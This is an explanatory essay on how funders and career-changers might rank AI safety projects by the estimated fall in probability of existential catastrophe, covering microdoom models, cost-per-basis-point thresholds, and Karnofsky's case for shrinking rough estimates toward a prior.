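# Ranking AI safety projects and careers by how much they lower the probability of catastrophe

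## How a probability of catastrophe becomes a ranking of projects

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. Many of the people who do or fund this work worry most about the worst cases, in which AI systems escape human control or let a small group seize power permanently. The projects that might help vary widely. One team wants money to study how to detect deception in AI models, another wants to campaign for a law requiring companies to test their models before release, and a third wants to run a programme that trains mathematics graduates as safety researchers, a kind of work known as field-building.

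A foundation with a few million dollars can't fund every project, and a person has only one career, so both have to choose. But papers, laws and trained people have no natural common measure. One proposal is to estimate how much each project would lower the probability of catastrophe, divide that by its cost, and start with the project that has the highest ratio.

### Catastrophes and units

Catastrophe here means an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Existential Risks* as an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but Bostrom counts it as endurable rather than existential because humanity could recover.

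An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that counting only extinction would leave out cases that seem about as bad, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ends, or a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation. Greaves also notes a drawback of the wider definition. On some versions of it, people living just after a takeover couldn't be certain that a catastrophe had happened, because they couldn't be certain that the takeover was permanent.

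P(doom) is the informal name for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Published figures differ widely, and they often aren't estimates of the same thing. *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* gives 2.76% for the next 15 years, compared with the 10%, 20% or 50% that other experts give for the next few decades. Those figures are higher partly because of disagreement about the risk and partly because they cover a longer period.

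No single project is likely to change P(doom) by much, so people measure a project's effect in small units. A basis point is 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, and 100 microdooms make a basis point.

It also matters whether a fall is absolute or relative. A project that takes the risk from 20% to 18% lowers it by 2 percentage points in absolute terms and by 10% in relative terms, and a fundraiser will be tempted to quote the 10%. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, contains a guess that 10,000 determined people could together lower the risks from AI by 1%, which would be at least as good as saving 80 million lives, or 8,000 lives each. That sum only works if the 1% is absolute, because 80 million is 1% of everyone alive. One percentage point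 shared among 10,000 people is one microdoom each. If the 1% were relative and the risk stood at 10%, the group would have removed a tenth of a percentage point, and each member would have saved 800 lives.

A project deserves credit only for its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. A participant in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off* (2021), an online discussion among effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time), applied this to the roughly 100 people then researching existential risk. The participant defined their value as the risk in a world without them minus the risk in ours.

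Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10% without a group of 100 safety researchers and is 5% with them. The average researcher has then lowered the risk by 0.05 percentage points. The next one to join may lower it by less, if the others have already taken the best problems, or by more, if the newcomer is unusually good. A funder deciding on the next grant needs to know this marginal effect, meaning what one more person or dollar changes, and the average can be a bad guide to it.

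### The formula, and the term that cancels

The basic calculation is short:

expected value per dollar = (fall in probability × value of avoiding the catastrophe) ÷ cost

Expected value is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of a success therefore counts the same as a certain success a tenth of the size.

People who agree about nearly everything else can differ by many orders of magnitude on the value of avoiding the catastrophe. For example, some may count only the 8 billion people now alive, while others include everyone who might live over millions of years. They don't have to settle this to rank projects. Call the value V, and suppose project A lowers the probability of catastrophe by *a* and costs *c*, while project B lowers it by *b* and costs *d*. A ranks above B if *a*V/*c* is greater than *b*V/*d*. As long as V is positive, it cancels,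 leaving a comparison of *a*/*c* with *b*/*d*. So two people who agree on the probabilities and costs should rank the projects the same way, even if one cares only about people alive today and the other cares about the next billion years.

Ranking projects by how much they lower the probability of catastrophe works only if they aim to prevent the same catastrophe, or catastrophes that are about equally bad. Projects to prevent AI takeover and AI-enabled dictatorship might not meet this condition. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than lasting tyranny has to weight each reduction in probability by how bad the catastrophe would be. The estimates also have to cover the same time span, since a project that lowers risk over the next decade by one basis point may not lower risk over the century by the same amount.

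V also matters when deciding whether to fund something at all. A funding bar is the lowest expected return at which a funder will still make a grant, and *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off* is an attempt to set one in dollars per basis point. One participant counted only people alive today. With 7 billion people, a basis point is worth 700,000 lives, which comes to $3.5 billion at $5,000 a life (about what the best global health charities need to save one). The person who asked the question was comfortable paying only about $100 million per basis point and leaned against paying $1 billion. Both answers can be right, because $3.5 billion is what a basis point would be worth, and a funder with limited money should refuse to pay that much while cheaper ones are available. The $100 million figure was a rough guess, and in 2022 the questioner added a warning against basing large decisions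 on it.

A person choosing a career can compare options by how much risk each year of their work would remove. The ranking then depends on what that person is good at. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* estimates that a field's top performers often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer. A gifted lobbyist and a gifted mathematician could therefore be right to take different jobs even if they agreed on every number in a funder's table.

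### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

An older way of setting priorities turns out to be the same calculation in pieces. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created it, and 80,000 Hours developed it to compare whole problems, such as malaria and climate change. It splits the good that an extra dollar does into three ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

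When the three ratios are multiplied, the intermediate terms cancel. The first ratio is scale, or how much good it would do to solve the problem. The second is tractability, which 80,000 Hours also calls solvability, and it measures the share of the problem that would be solved if resources doubled. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that 80,000 Hours scored solvability qualitatively before redefining it as this percentage. The three terms couldn't be multiplied if solvability weren't a quantity. The third ratio is neglectedness. An extra million dollars doubles the resources of a field that has one million but adds only 0.01% to those of a field that has ten billion.

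Suppose a problem adds 10 percentage points to the risk of extinction, 1,000 people work on it, and doubling their number would solve a tenth of it. The 1,000 extra people would then lower the risk by one percentage point, an average of 0.001 percentage points, or 10 microdooms, each. 80,000 Hours does the same calculation with scores on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, so that users can add instead of multiplying. This hypothetical problem scores 16 for scale, 6 for neglectedness and 6 for solvability, for a total of 28. In the organisation's conversion table, 28 corresponds to a 0.001% fall in existential risk per extra person, which is also 10 microdooms.

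Neglectedness matters so much because 80,000 Hours expects returns to diminish, most likely logarithmically. On that assumption, each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the last, and one more person in a field of 100 does ten times as much as one more in a field of 1,000. 80,000 Hours applies this to AI risk and global health: if the two were equally large and AI risk had 1% of the resources of global health, extra work on AI would be about 100 times as effective. 80,000 Hours thinks AI risk is larger in scale but harder to make progress on, and it still settles on a factor of 100 as a rough compromise between considerations that raise and lower the estimate.

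80,000 Hours now uses the framework mostly as a guide to judgement. It still ranks problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability, and looks for where one more person would add most given how society already spends its effort. Loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics are nearly tied at the top, though the organisation is “pretty sure” that its ranking is wrong in some ways. Its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) removed “meta” problems, such as building the effective altruism movement, from the list, partly because they had always been hard to rank against the problems they are meant to help with. A funder comparing a training programme with a research project has much the same difficulty.

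Ranking problems is not enough to rank projects. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues for counting the people and money behind a particular solution, since nearly all the people and money in a crowded field can go to approaches that don't work, leaving a good one almost untouched. That seems right, and it favours estimating each project directly. But 80,000 Hours adopted the three-part framework because direct estimates are so hard to make in some areas, such as political advocacy and original research, and AI safety funders pay for a lot of both.

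### Two invented projects

Suppose a technical project costs $2 million and would lower the probability of catastrophe by half a basis point. A political campaign costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of getting a law passed that would lower the probability by two basis points. The law has no chance of passing without the campaign.

| Project | Cost | Expected fall in risk | Cost per basis point |
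|---|---|---|---|
| Technical project | $2 million | 0.5 basis points | $4 million |
| Campaign, 10% chance of the law | $1 million | 0.2 basis points | $5 million |
| Campaign, 15% chance of the law | $1 million | 0.3 basis points | $3.3 million |

The technical project ranks higher if the campaign's chance of success is 10%, the two tie at 12.5%, and the campaign ranks higher at 15%. It's hard to imagine evidence that would let anyone say confidently that a campaign's chance is 15% rather than 10%. When 80,000 Hours compares whole problems, it considers them close if their scores differ by three points or less, and three points on its scale is a factor of about 30. By comparison, the technical project's lead in the table is only 25%.

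Accounting for the counterfactual can change the result as much. If the law had a 4% chance of passing anyway, the campaign gets credit for only six of the 10 percentage points, and a basis point bought this way costs $8.3 million. The technical project's half a basis point is also a guess, and if the true figure is 0.4, the project loses its lead over a campaign credited with the full 10%.

A fixed budget can complicate the ranking even when the estimates are exact. Suppose a funder with $2 million chooses the 15% campaign because it removes more risk per dollar. The campaign removes 0.3 basis points and leaves $1 million unspent. The technical project would have removed 0.5, so the campaign is the right choice only if the remaining $1 million can remove at least 0.2 basis points elsewhere. A funder with $3 million who believed the estimates and was willing to pay $100 million per basis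 point would fund both projects, since both cost far less than that.

People who have studied such calculations closely hold three views on how to use them. Some would rank projects directly by how much risk they remove, because any other ranking rests on the same guesses without stating them. Others would measure intermediate results, such as good research, new laws and newly trained researchers, and rely on experienced people to judge how much these reduce the risk. Still others think nobody knows the probabilities well enough to use them to set priorities.

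## The case for ranking projects directly by the risk they remove

A funder who judges projects by what they visibly produce is still guessing how much each one lowers the risk of catastrophe, just without writing the guess down. Suppose a research group expects to publish six good papers and a training programme expects to produce 20 new researchers. To choose between them, the funder has to decide how many papers a new researcher is worth, and it's hard to see what could make one answer better than another except how much papers and researchers lower the risk.

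NunoSempere (2026) accepts this argument in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, though he prefers to count papers and other intermediate products where he can. He wrote the essay for SoGive, which assesses grants, some years before publishing it. He is more critical of checklists that add up a project's scores on several features. A project with twice the total score needn't be twice as good, and may even be worse if the checklist gives too little weight to the most important features.

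Explicit numbers also make disagreements more useful. Two people who disagree about whether a law would do more good than a laboratory have little to discuss if they state only their conclusions. If one of them estimates that a campaign has a 10% chance of passing a law that would lower the risk of catastrophe by two basis points, the other can dispute either number. *Introducing Impact List* (2026) announced a website that lets the public dispute estimates in this way. It ranks 73 wealthy philanthropists by the number of lives their donations are expected to save. Readers who disagree with the ranking can change the assumed cost of saving a life in any of 28 areas, the time horizon or the discount rate, and share a link to the new ranking.

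The ranking doesn't depend on how valuable the future is, but it may depend on how long the danger lasts. Suppose a project would lower the risk over the next ten years by one basis point. If the danger ends after ten years, the project lowers total risk by one basis point. If the danger continues at the same level for a thousand years, a civilisation that survives this decade will probably suffer a catastrophe later, so the project lowers total risk by far less. The length of the danger wouldn't change the order of two projects that both work this decade, but it could change the order of a quick project and a slow one.

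The hard part is estimating how much risk a project removes, because a randomised trial would require many copies of the Earth. An evaluator can instead write out the steps by which a project might help, guess the chance of success at each, and multiply. For a single researcher, this means multiplying the chance that the research agenda is sound by the chance that the work prevents a catastrophe nothing else would have prevented. NunoSempere finds the product too small to have any feel for, so he prefers to estimate the effect of everyone in the field and work down to one person.

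### The microdooms model

A simple model from 2023 works down in this way and gives its answer in microdooms. Its creator called it extremely naive, and it takes for granted that the risk from AI is above 20%. It needs three inputs: the number of people now in AI safety (*n*), an ideal number (*N*), and the number of percentage points by which a field of the ideal size would lower the risk (*A*). Returns diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours also expects:

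total fall in risk = *A* × ln(*n*) ÷ ln(*N*)

When *n* equals *N*, the two logarithms cancel and the fall is *A*, as it should be. To find the effect of one more person, subtract the total for *n* people from the total for *n* + 1. The difference between ln(*n* + 1) and ln(*n*) is very nearly 1/*n* when *n* is large, so:

effect of one more person = *A* ÷ (*n* × ln(*N*))

The model's creator set *A* at 20 percentage points, *N* at 100,000 and *n* at 350. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5, so the formula gives 49 microdooms for one more career. Two more people would together remove about one basis point of risk. If the field already has 1,100 people, one more career removes about 16 microdooms, and this falls to one microdoom when the field reaches about 17,000.

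The ideal size matters least of the inputs, though it seems the least certain. Raising it a hundredfold, to 10 million people, only lowers the answer from 49 to 35. The answer depends more on an assumption that isn't listed as an input, which is that the first 350 people achieve slightly more than half of everything a field of 100,000 could ever do. The first formula gives a total of 10.2 percentage points for those 350 people, because each doubling is worth 1.2 points and the field had doubled more than eight times before it reached that size.

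That seems like a lot to have achieved. It also settles the answer, because if *E* is the total fall in risk so far, the second formula becomes:

effect of one more person = *E* ÷ (*n* × ln(*n*))

Both *A* and *N* have dropped out, so a person who accepts logarithmic returns can estimate the next person's effect knowing only how many people are in the field and how much they have achieved. If 350 people have lowered the risk by 10.2 percentage points, the next one removes 49 microdooms, compared with about five if they have lowered it by one point.

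Returns may also not be logarithmic. If they were, the second person ever to work on AI safety would have done more than 200 times as much good as the 351st will. Some people suspect that returns rise over part of the range, because a brilliant researcher might have no chance of solving the problem alone but a fair chance with an organisation. The simplest alternative is to assume that returns are linear. If going from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, and everyone contributes equally, each new person removes about 10 microdooms.

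### Why one version gives 286 and another 49

A third version drops the assumption that people are interchangeable. It supposes that the current 350 people have lowered the risk by 10 points and that 10% of them produced 90% of that reduction, following a Pareto distribution, a lopsided spread often found in wealth. The mean is 286 microdooms per person and the median is 31. Even someone at the 90th percentile, with 269, is below the mean. An exact Pareto curve with that split would put the median nearer 25 and the 90th percentile nearer 120, so the typical person may do slightly worse than in the published figures. The top 35 people would average about 2,600 microdooms each.

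The Pareto version's 286 is an average per person, while the logarithmic version's 49 is the marginal effect, or what the 351st person would add. The difference between these figures therefore doesn't mean that the Pareto version is about six times as optimistic. Its average of 286 is 10 percentage points divided by 350 people. The logarithmic version credits the same 350 people with 10.2 points, so its average is 291. With logarithmic returns, the average is always ln(*n*) times the marginal effect, and the natural logarithm of 350 is 5.9.

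Both numbers are useful. A person deciding whether to join the field should start with 49 and adjust for how good they expect to be. But 49 doesn't work for dividing up credit for the past, because 350 people at 49 microdooms each account for only 1.7 percentage points, leaving the other 8.5 credited to nobody. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides credit more fairly. It averages each person's marginal effect over every order in which the group could have assembled, so the shares add up to the total. For 350 interchangeable people, the Shapley value is the average, 291.

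A newcomer who knows nothing about their own prospects should expect the mean rather than the median of 31, because they have a one-in-ten chance of ending up in the top 35, who do most of the work. But most people know something about their prospects, and for most of them that knowledge should lower the estimate.

The model's creator concluded that one more person removes at least one microdoom in every version of the model. With logarithmic returns, that holds only if the field has already lowered the risk by at least 0.2 percentage points with 350 people, or nearly 0.8 with 1,100. NunoSempere puts the field's total effect between 0.01 and 2 percentage points and considers five points definitely too high. Under his range, the 351st person removes between a twentieth of a microdoom and just under 10 microdooms.

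### What to pay for a basis point

A funder needs to know how much a project costs as well as how much risk it removes. If a career lasts 20 years and costs $100,000 a year, one more person costs $2 million. If each person removes 49 microdooms, the price is about $4 million per basis point of risk removed. If each removes 16, it is about $13 million. To judge whether such a price is good, the funder needs a standard to compare it with. NunoSempere offers a threshold for accepting projects eagerly, another for rejecting them out of hand, and a benchmark in between.

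He gets the bar for eager acceptance by dividing all the money available for reducing existential risk by the total risk. He estimated the money at $3 billion to $15 billion, mostly Open Philanthropy's, and the risk from all causes, not only AI, at 7% to 30% over roughly the next century. If that money could bring the risk to zero, it would be very well spent, and the average cost would be about $5.4 million per basis point, with a range of $1.5 million to $13 million.

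The bar of $5.4 million per basis point is safest when $15 billion is too little to end all existential risk, and nobody expects it to be enough. Suppose the funders buy the cheapest reductions first and run out of money before they have removed all the risk. They have then paid more than $5.4 million per basis point on average, because that is what the average would be if the same money had removed all of it. Their last purchase cost at least as much as the average, so any project at $5.4 million per basis point or less was cheap enough to fund. If the money is enough to remove all the risk, they can afford every project anyway. The bar depends on its inputs, and a fund twice as large would double it.

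For the ceiling, NunoSempere imagines the largest effort that humanity could plausibly make against a threat like AI or a pandemic. It employs 10 million to 100 million people for five to 50 years, pays them $20,000 to $200,000 a year, and takes the risk from 100% to zero. The middle of the resulting range is about $3 billion per basis point. He concedes that a price too high for all humanity isn't logically too high for one small donor, who may care more about the future than governments do. Still, a project above the ceiling uses an approach that couldn't solve the problem even if the whole world took it up, and he would reject it at once. (The $3 billion is a median and the $5.4 million a mean. The median of the lower bar is $4.2 million.)

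The gap between the bars is a factor of several hundred, and most projects that anyone would seriously propose fall inside it. So he adds technical safety research as a benchmark, on the reasoning that if a project does worse than the research a funder could easily support instead, the funder should support the research. He estimates its cost from the whole field's record:

| Input | Low | High |
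|---|---|---|
| Fall in existential risk so far | 0.01 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| People in the field | 300 | 10,000 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| Average years worked so far | 3 | 7 |

Multiplying the last three rows and dividing by the first gives the cost per basis point. The values most favorable to research give $315,000, and the least favorable give $10.5 billion. NunoSempere's range is narrower, $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, presumably because he treats each input as a probability distribution and four extremes rarely coincide. His median is $27 million, though the mean is thousands of times higher.

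Nearly all of that width comes from the number of people, which varies by a factor of 33, and the fall in risk, which varies by a factor of 200. The cost of a researcher and the average time worked are each uncertain by a factor of about two. The range for the number of people is wide mainly because he allows for researchers whose work is useful for safety even though they don't call it that. He explains the upper limit for the fall in risk as a judgement that 2% was reasonable, and the lower one as a judgement that the field's effect wasn't completely negligible. SoGive noted that the true fall could be greater, the field smaller, the careers much shorter and the people more expensive. The first three corrections would make research look cheaper, and the last would make it look more expensive.

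A worse problem is that the field may have raised the risk. People who worried early about AI risk helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and their warnings may have led less scrupulous people to see AI as worth investing in. NunoSempere counts only the good the field has done, on the grounds that technical research is relatively harmless and that the world has already noticed AI. That assumption is reasonable for the next grant, but less reasonable in this calculation, which bases its figure for the next grant on the field's whole history.

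### What a basis point is worth

Other published figures are far higher, reaching tens of billions of dollars. Much of the difference is unrelated to AI. NunoSempere thinks people have confused the value of averting a risk with what a funder should pay to avert it. For example, he values good headphones at $6,000 or more, but it would be silly to pay that when shops sell excellent ones for less than $500.

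*Worth* depends on how much one cares about the people a catastrophe would kill and about their descendants. The $3.5 billion per basis point from the 2021 discussion among effective altruists is an estimate of worth. In the same discussion, NunoSempere got $70 billion by including future people. He assumed a steady population of 7 billion, valued each person at $5,000 a year, and discounted each later year by 5%. The result depends heavily on the discount rate. With a population of 10 billion, $10,000 per person and a discount rate of 0.01%, the same formula gives $100 trillion.

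Governments have reason to start from what reducing risk is worth. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* infers that avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output. If AI poses that risk over two decades, spending 5% of national income each year to avoid it could be justified. At $10 million a life, removing one basis point (0.01 percentage points) of risk is worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion for the population of the United States. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, likewise argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on giving great weight to the far future. A foundation, however, can save a life through global health for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times cheaper than the official American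 value, so it learns very little from showing that a project saves lives for less than $10 million each.

$3.5 billion is a sensible break-even price for a foundation that is choosing between AI safety and malaria, counts only people alive today, and thinks a catastrophe would kill them all. Even then, the better choice can depend on how much is spent. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* includes an estimate that AI safety saves present lives at a lower cost than the best global health charities, but only for roughly the first $3 billion. A foundation that has already decided to spend its money on existential risk should ignore the break-even price and consider what else its money would buy.

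Linch Zhang, who started the 2021 discussion, was asking about this second kind of price. He was comfortable with $100 million, would go to about $300 million if a grant couldn't wait, and at $1 billion would fund more study and perhaps provide some seed money. He recalled at least one project, which he wouldn't name, that funders had rejected but came to accept over a few years, and he based his figures on the price that change implied. By 2022 he suspected the true figure was higher, but he thought overpaying was a worse mistake than underpaying.

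Another participant asked how much the risk would rise if effective altruists lost money, assuming they have $50 billion and the risk over the next century is 10%. The participant guessed that losing $2 billion would raise the risk to 10.13%, which is 13 basis points at $154 million each. Losing all $50 billion would raise it to 17%, or $71 million per basis point. The $71 million figure is an average, while the $154 million figure is closer to the marginal cost and so is the one to use for setting a bar. A third participant began at $50 million per basis point, but lowered the figure to $25 million after deciding they wouldn't take $50 million away from good organisations in exchange for a one-basis-point reduction in risk.

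The figure of $20 billion per basis point sometimes attributed to Open Philanthropy is harder to classify. It comes from *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, an interview in which Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation, told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours about its "last dollar" project. If returns diminish, the last dollar a foundation spends will do the least good, and every dollar it spends now is one it can't spend later. So it should fund anything that does more good per dollar than the last dollar would, and save the rest of its money.

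To estimate how much good the last dollar might do, Cotra looked for something that could usefully absorb billions, and chose faster vaccines and treatments for new diseases. She assumed that the world would learn to stop new pathogens quickly in any case, and that the money would bring this forward by several months to a year, removing the risk of a catastrophic pandemic during that time. She estimated $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point, and thought this rather good because it was less than two years of world output. But she meant it as a conservative estimate of what a very large budget could buy, and she thought AI work was more cost-effective, so a funder who uses $20 billion per basis point as the bar for AI grants will fund nearly everything.

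A newer estimate comes from *Introducing Impact List*. The site treats a donation to AI safety as buying changes in the probability of catastrophe, and a commenter puts the price at $1.2 million per microprobability (another name for a microdoom), or $120 million per basis point. Another figure from the discussion, $137 per life saved over the next century, is roughly consistent with this, because a microdoom is about 8,000 present lives and 8,000 times $137 is $1.1 million. In the same discussion, the estimate for policy work on feeding people after a disaster is about $170 per life, close enough that a small change in the assumptions would reverse the ranking.

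The table puts all these figures in one unit. The rows for the microdooms model assume $2 million a career.

| Figure | Dollars per basis point | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Microdooms model, 350 people | $4 million | Cost of adding one person |
| NunoSempere's lower bar | $5.4 million | Price at which to fund eagerly |
| Microdooms model, 1,100 people | $13 million | Cost of adding one person |
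| NunoSempere, technical research | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | Average cost of the field so far |
| Impact List, AI safety | $120 million | Cost of risk reduction through donations |
| Zhang | $100 million to $1 billion | Prices a funder might consider |
| NunoSempere's ceiling | $3 billion | Price above which to refuse |
| People alive today, $5,000 each | $3.5 billion | Worth |
| Cotra, response to pandemics | $20 billion | Cost of a programme that could absorb billions |
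| NunoSempere in 2021 | $70 billion | Worth, with future people discounted |
| Americans alive today, $10 million each | $340 billion | Worth |

Four of the estimates fall near $100 million, but they are much weaker evidence than four separate measurements would be. Zhang said that other people had reached similar numbers independently, but he also worried about people copying his. NunoSempere mentions a private set of estimates that works backwards from Zhang's numbers. Impact List's figures come largely from language models, which its creator told to synthesise existing research, much of it by effective altruists.

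### Where the field's record matters

A weak guess about how much the field has lowered the risk doesn't always spoil a ranking. Suppose a funder judges one research grant to be twice as good per dollar as average safety work, and another to be half as good. Both grants look like much better value if the field as a whole has lowered the risk by two percentage points than if it has lowered it by a hundredth of a point. In either case the first is four times as good as the second, because the field's total effect cancels out of the comparison, much as the value of the future does.

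Comparing research with a political campaign whose effect the funder has estimated step by step requires an estimate of how much the whole research field has lowered the risk. Suppose 1,000 people have worked in the field for five years at $100,000 a year, for a total of $500 million. The invented campaign has a 10% chance of passing its law and costs $5 million per basis point of risk removed. If the field has lowered the risk by one percentage point, research has on average cost the same. If it has lowered the risk by two points, research has cost half as much as the campaign per basis point, and if by only a tenth of a point, ten times as much. But if returns are logarithmic, the next researcher achieves only about a seventh of the average, so the field must have lowered the risk by about seven points before more research beats the campaign. In the microdooms model, 350 people account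 for a larger reduction than that, while NunoSempere thinks even five points is out of the question.

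## The case for ranking by nearer outputs and expert judgement

Nobody can measure whether AI safety research has lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 or 7 percentage points. Some funders conclude that estimates of risk reduction are too noisy for ranking projects. They prefer to look at results they can observe, such as papers and laws, and to rely on well-informed people to judge which projects matter most.

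### Pulling a rough estimate towards the average

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the main argument for this view in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was writing about charity in general, but he also disputed the claim that preventing human extinction must be the best cause because even a tiny chance of success would be worth so much. He objected to ranking options by their estimated value alone, however unreliable the estimates. For example, someone might be able to save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guess wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If they went by estimated value alone, they would fund the research and let the child drown.

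Karnofsky's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what one would expect of such a project before seeing the estimate. The website BeerAdvocate did something similar by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real reviews. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars scores 4.70.

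Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so the weights have to come from how uncertain the prior and the estimate are. GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to work out the mathematics. If both uncertainties follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best guess is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. When the prior is zero, this simplifies to:

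adjusted estimate = estimate × *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²)

Here *s* is the spread of the prior and *e* is the error in the estimate, both as standard deviations. Projects tend to differ by multiples, so it's easier to measure their value per dollar in powers of ten. The median project is at 0, one 10 times as good is at 1, and one 100 times as good is at 2. Suppose *s* is 0.5, so that about two-thirds of projects are within a factor of three of the median. A funder is choosing between a research grant with a fairly solid estimate and a treaty campaign with a very rough one.

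| | Research grant | Treaty campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1 (10 times average) | 2 (100 times average) |
| Error | 0.5 | 2 |
| Weight on the estimate | 50% | 6% |
| Adjusted estimate | 0.5 (about 3 times average) | 0.12 (about 1.3 times average) |

The campaign looked 10 times as good as the grant, but after the adjustment it is less than half as good. Cautious people often divide a shaky estimate by some round number, but Karnofsky thinks these cuts are usually far too small and have no clear connection to how weak the estimate is. Dividing the campaign's estimate by 10 would only bring it level with the grant's original estimate, whereas the formula divides it by 76.

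Karnofsky gives more weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis. The formula also justifies this, because independent errors partly cancel. But the campaign would need six independent estimates of 100 times average, each as rough as the first, to rank above the grant again.

The adjustment doesn't change the order of projects if their estimates are equally rough and they share a prior, because the formula then shrinks every estimate in the same proportion. A funder comparing ten similar research grants can rank them by the raw numbers, and needs the adjustment only to decide whether the best one clears the funding bar. But ranking research against politics by the raw numbers can put them in the wrong order, because the errors in their estimates are likely to differ.

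Choosing the highest estimate causes a further problem, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and someone estimates each with an unbiased error of one unit. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed. With 100 worthless options, the one with the highest estimate would look about 2.5 units better than it is. In a 2007 correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler still found that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values get further apart, since luck then has less effect on which option ranks highest. They also recommend pulling the estimates towards a prior.

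GiveWell has seen this kind of optimism in practice. Karnofsky reported that the more his team dug into a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism they found. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* describes major problems in one of the most prominent sets of estimates for aid. AI safety estimates have been checked much less, and there is far less to check them against.

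### The prior is a guess too

How far to adjust an estimate depends on how much projects actually differ, and people disagree about that. David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's essay, started from an estimate of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed that only one charity in 20 does so well. On those assumptions, the typical charity pays $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of 10,000, but only $260 if they differ by a factor of 10. Barry thought this was the main disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, which was more willing to rely on published estimates.

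The reversal in the table also depends on the prior's spread. With a spread of 2 instead of 0.5, the campaign comes out at 10 times average and the grant at just under 9. The two tie at a spread of about 1.9.

The case for the grant is weaker still for a funder who wants to maximise expected value. The adjusted figures in the table are medians, and a speculative project's mean is well above its median because it has a small chance of doing enormous good. Measured by means, the grant is worth 4.4 times the middle project and the campaign 2.4 times. The grant still ranks first, but the campaign overtakes it once the prior's spread exceeds about 0.8. Barry's factor of 10,000 corresponds to a spread of 1, which is above that threshold. So Karnofsky's argument shows that a funder can't rank projects by their raw estimates, but it doesn't show that solid projects always beat speculative ones.

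A participant in the online discussion *how much do you believe your results* makes a related objection. If the best projects are vastly better than the rest, say 10 standard deviations above the mean, then an ordinary amount of error will hardly ever hide them. The best AI safety projects may be that much better, and in one version of the microdooms model, a tenth of the people produce nine-tenths of the effect. But the errors in AI safety are also unusually large. NunoSempere's range for the cost of a basis point through research spans a factor of nearly 700.

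Karnofsky applied the formula to extravagant claims, such as a stranger's threat to harm a vast number of people unless he gets $10. If someone claims that an action has value X, in units of the prior's spread, and the error is as large as X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). This is about 0.1 when X is 10 and 0.01 when X is 100, so bigger claims deserve less attention. The philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, agreed that estimates need adjusting but replied that a normal or log-normal prior is the wrong one for such cases. He also pointed out that Karnofsky's argument is against calculating expected value badly, not against trying to maximise it.

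Amodei answered that expected value may be the right goal but a poor working method, because people often do better with intuition and rules of thumb than with explicit probabilities. Karnofsky didn't want funders to put numbers into his formula either. To choose a prior for a deworming charity, they would have to decide whether to compare it with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general. He thought his mind drew on many such comparisons at once, and that a formula limited to what he could name and justify might be less accurate. So he preferred to present an intuition openly as an intuition and let other people argue with it, though he admitted that this can become an excuse for believing what one wants.

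### How the large funders decide

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, now leaves more of its decisions to the staff who know each area best. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

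To move this much money, Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations and cut the number of approvals each grant needs. A typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million towards an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw other top mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

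Karnofsky's reasoning implies that a funder who investigates a project more briefly will judge its value less accurately, and so should trust its own enthusiasm less. Coefficient Giving thinks delay would do more harm than these errors. It believes that AI capable of transforming the world may arrive within a few years, and that new organisations need time to hire and grow, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. It expects to keep turning down good proposals, and says staff time is its main constraint.

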